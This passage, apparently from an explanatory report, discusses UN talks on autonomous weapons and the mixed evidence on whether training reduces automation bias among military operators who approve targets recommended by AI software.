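Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, notes that the members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

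### Whether training works

The states demand training on the assumption that it reduces automation bias, but the evidence for this is mixed. The West Point result is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues did not test whether training caused it. The 2010 review concluded that training could not prevent automation bias and found that simple practice did not overcome complacency.

The two don't necessarily conflict. Training might reduce errors without preventing them, and years at a military academy differ from a briefing before an experiment. A short course might even do harm at first. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI switched most. If learning about AI causes that pattern, an army that taught its analysts only the basics could make them more likely to switch.

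The content of training probably matters more than its length. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective design measures made users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. This is evidence about software design, but it suggests that operators should practise checking particular recommendations as well as hearing lectures on bias. The Patriot crew's training had neglected false alarms, so instructors could also plant some in an exercise and show crews which ones they had missed.

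Any trial of such training should include many correct recommendations, or a course that taught people to reject everything would look like a success. Schneider warns against both blanket trust and blanket distrust, and wants users to learn how to question a system's answers. The trial should also retest people some months later, after they have got used to the software.

Training can't give an officer more time than her unit allows. Marijan asks governments to provide operators and commanders with time, authority and institutional support as well as training. An analyst trained to look for a second source will still approve a target without one if she has 20 seconds and the source takes five minutes to find, unless she is allowed to leave the target unapproved.
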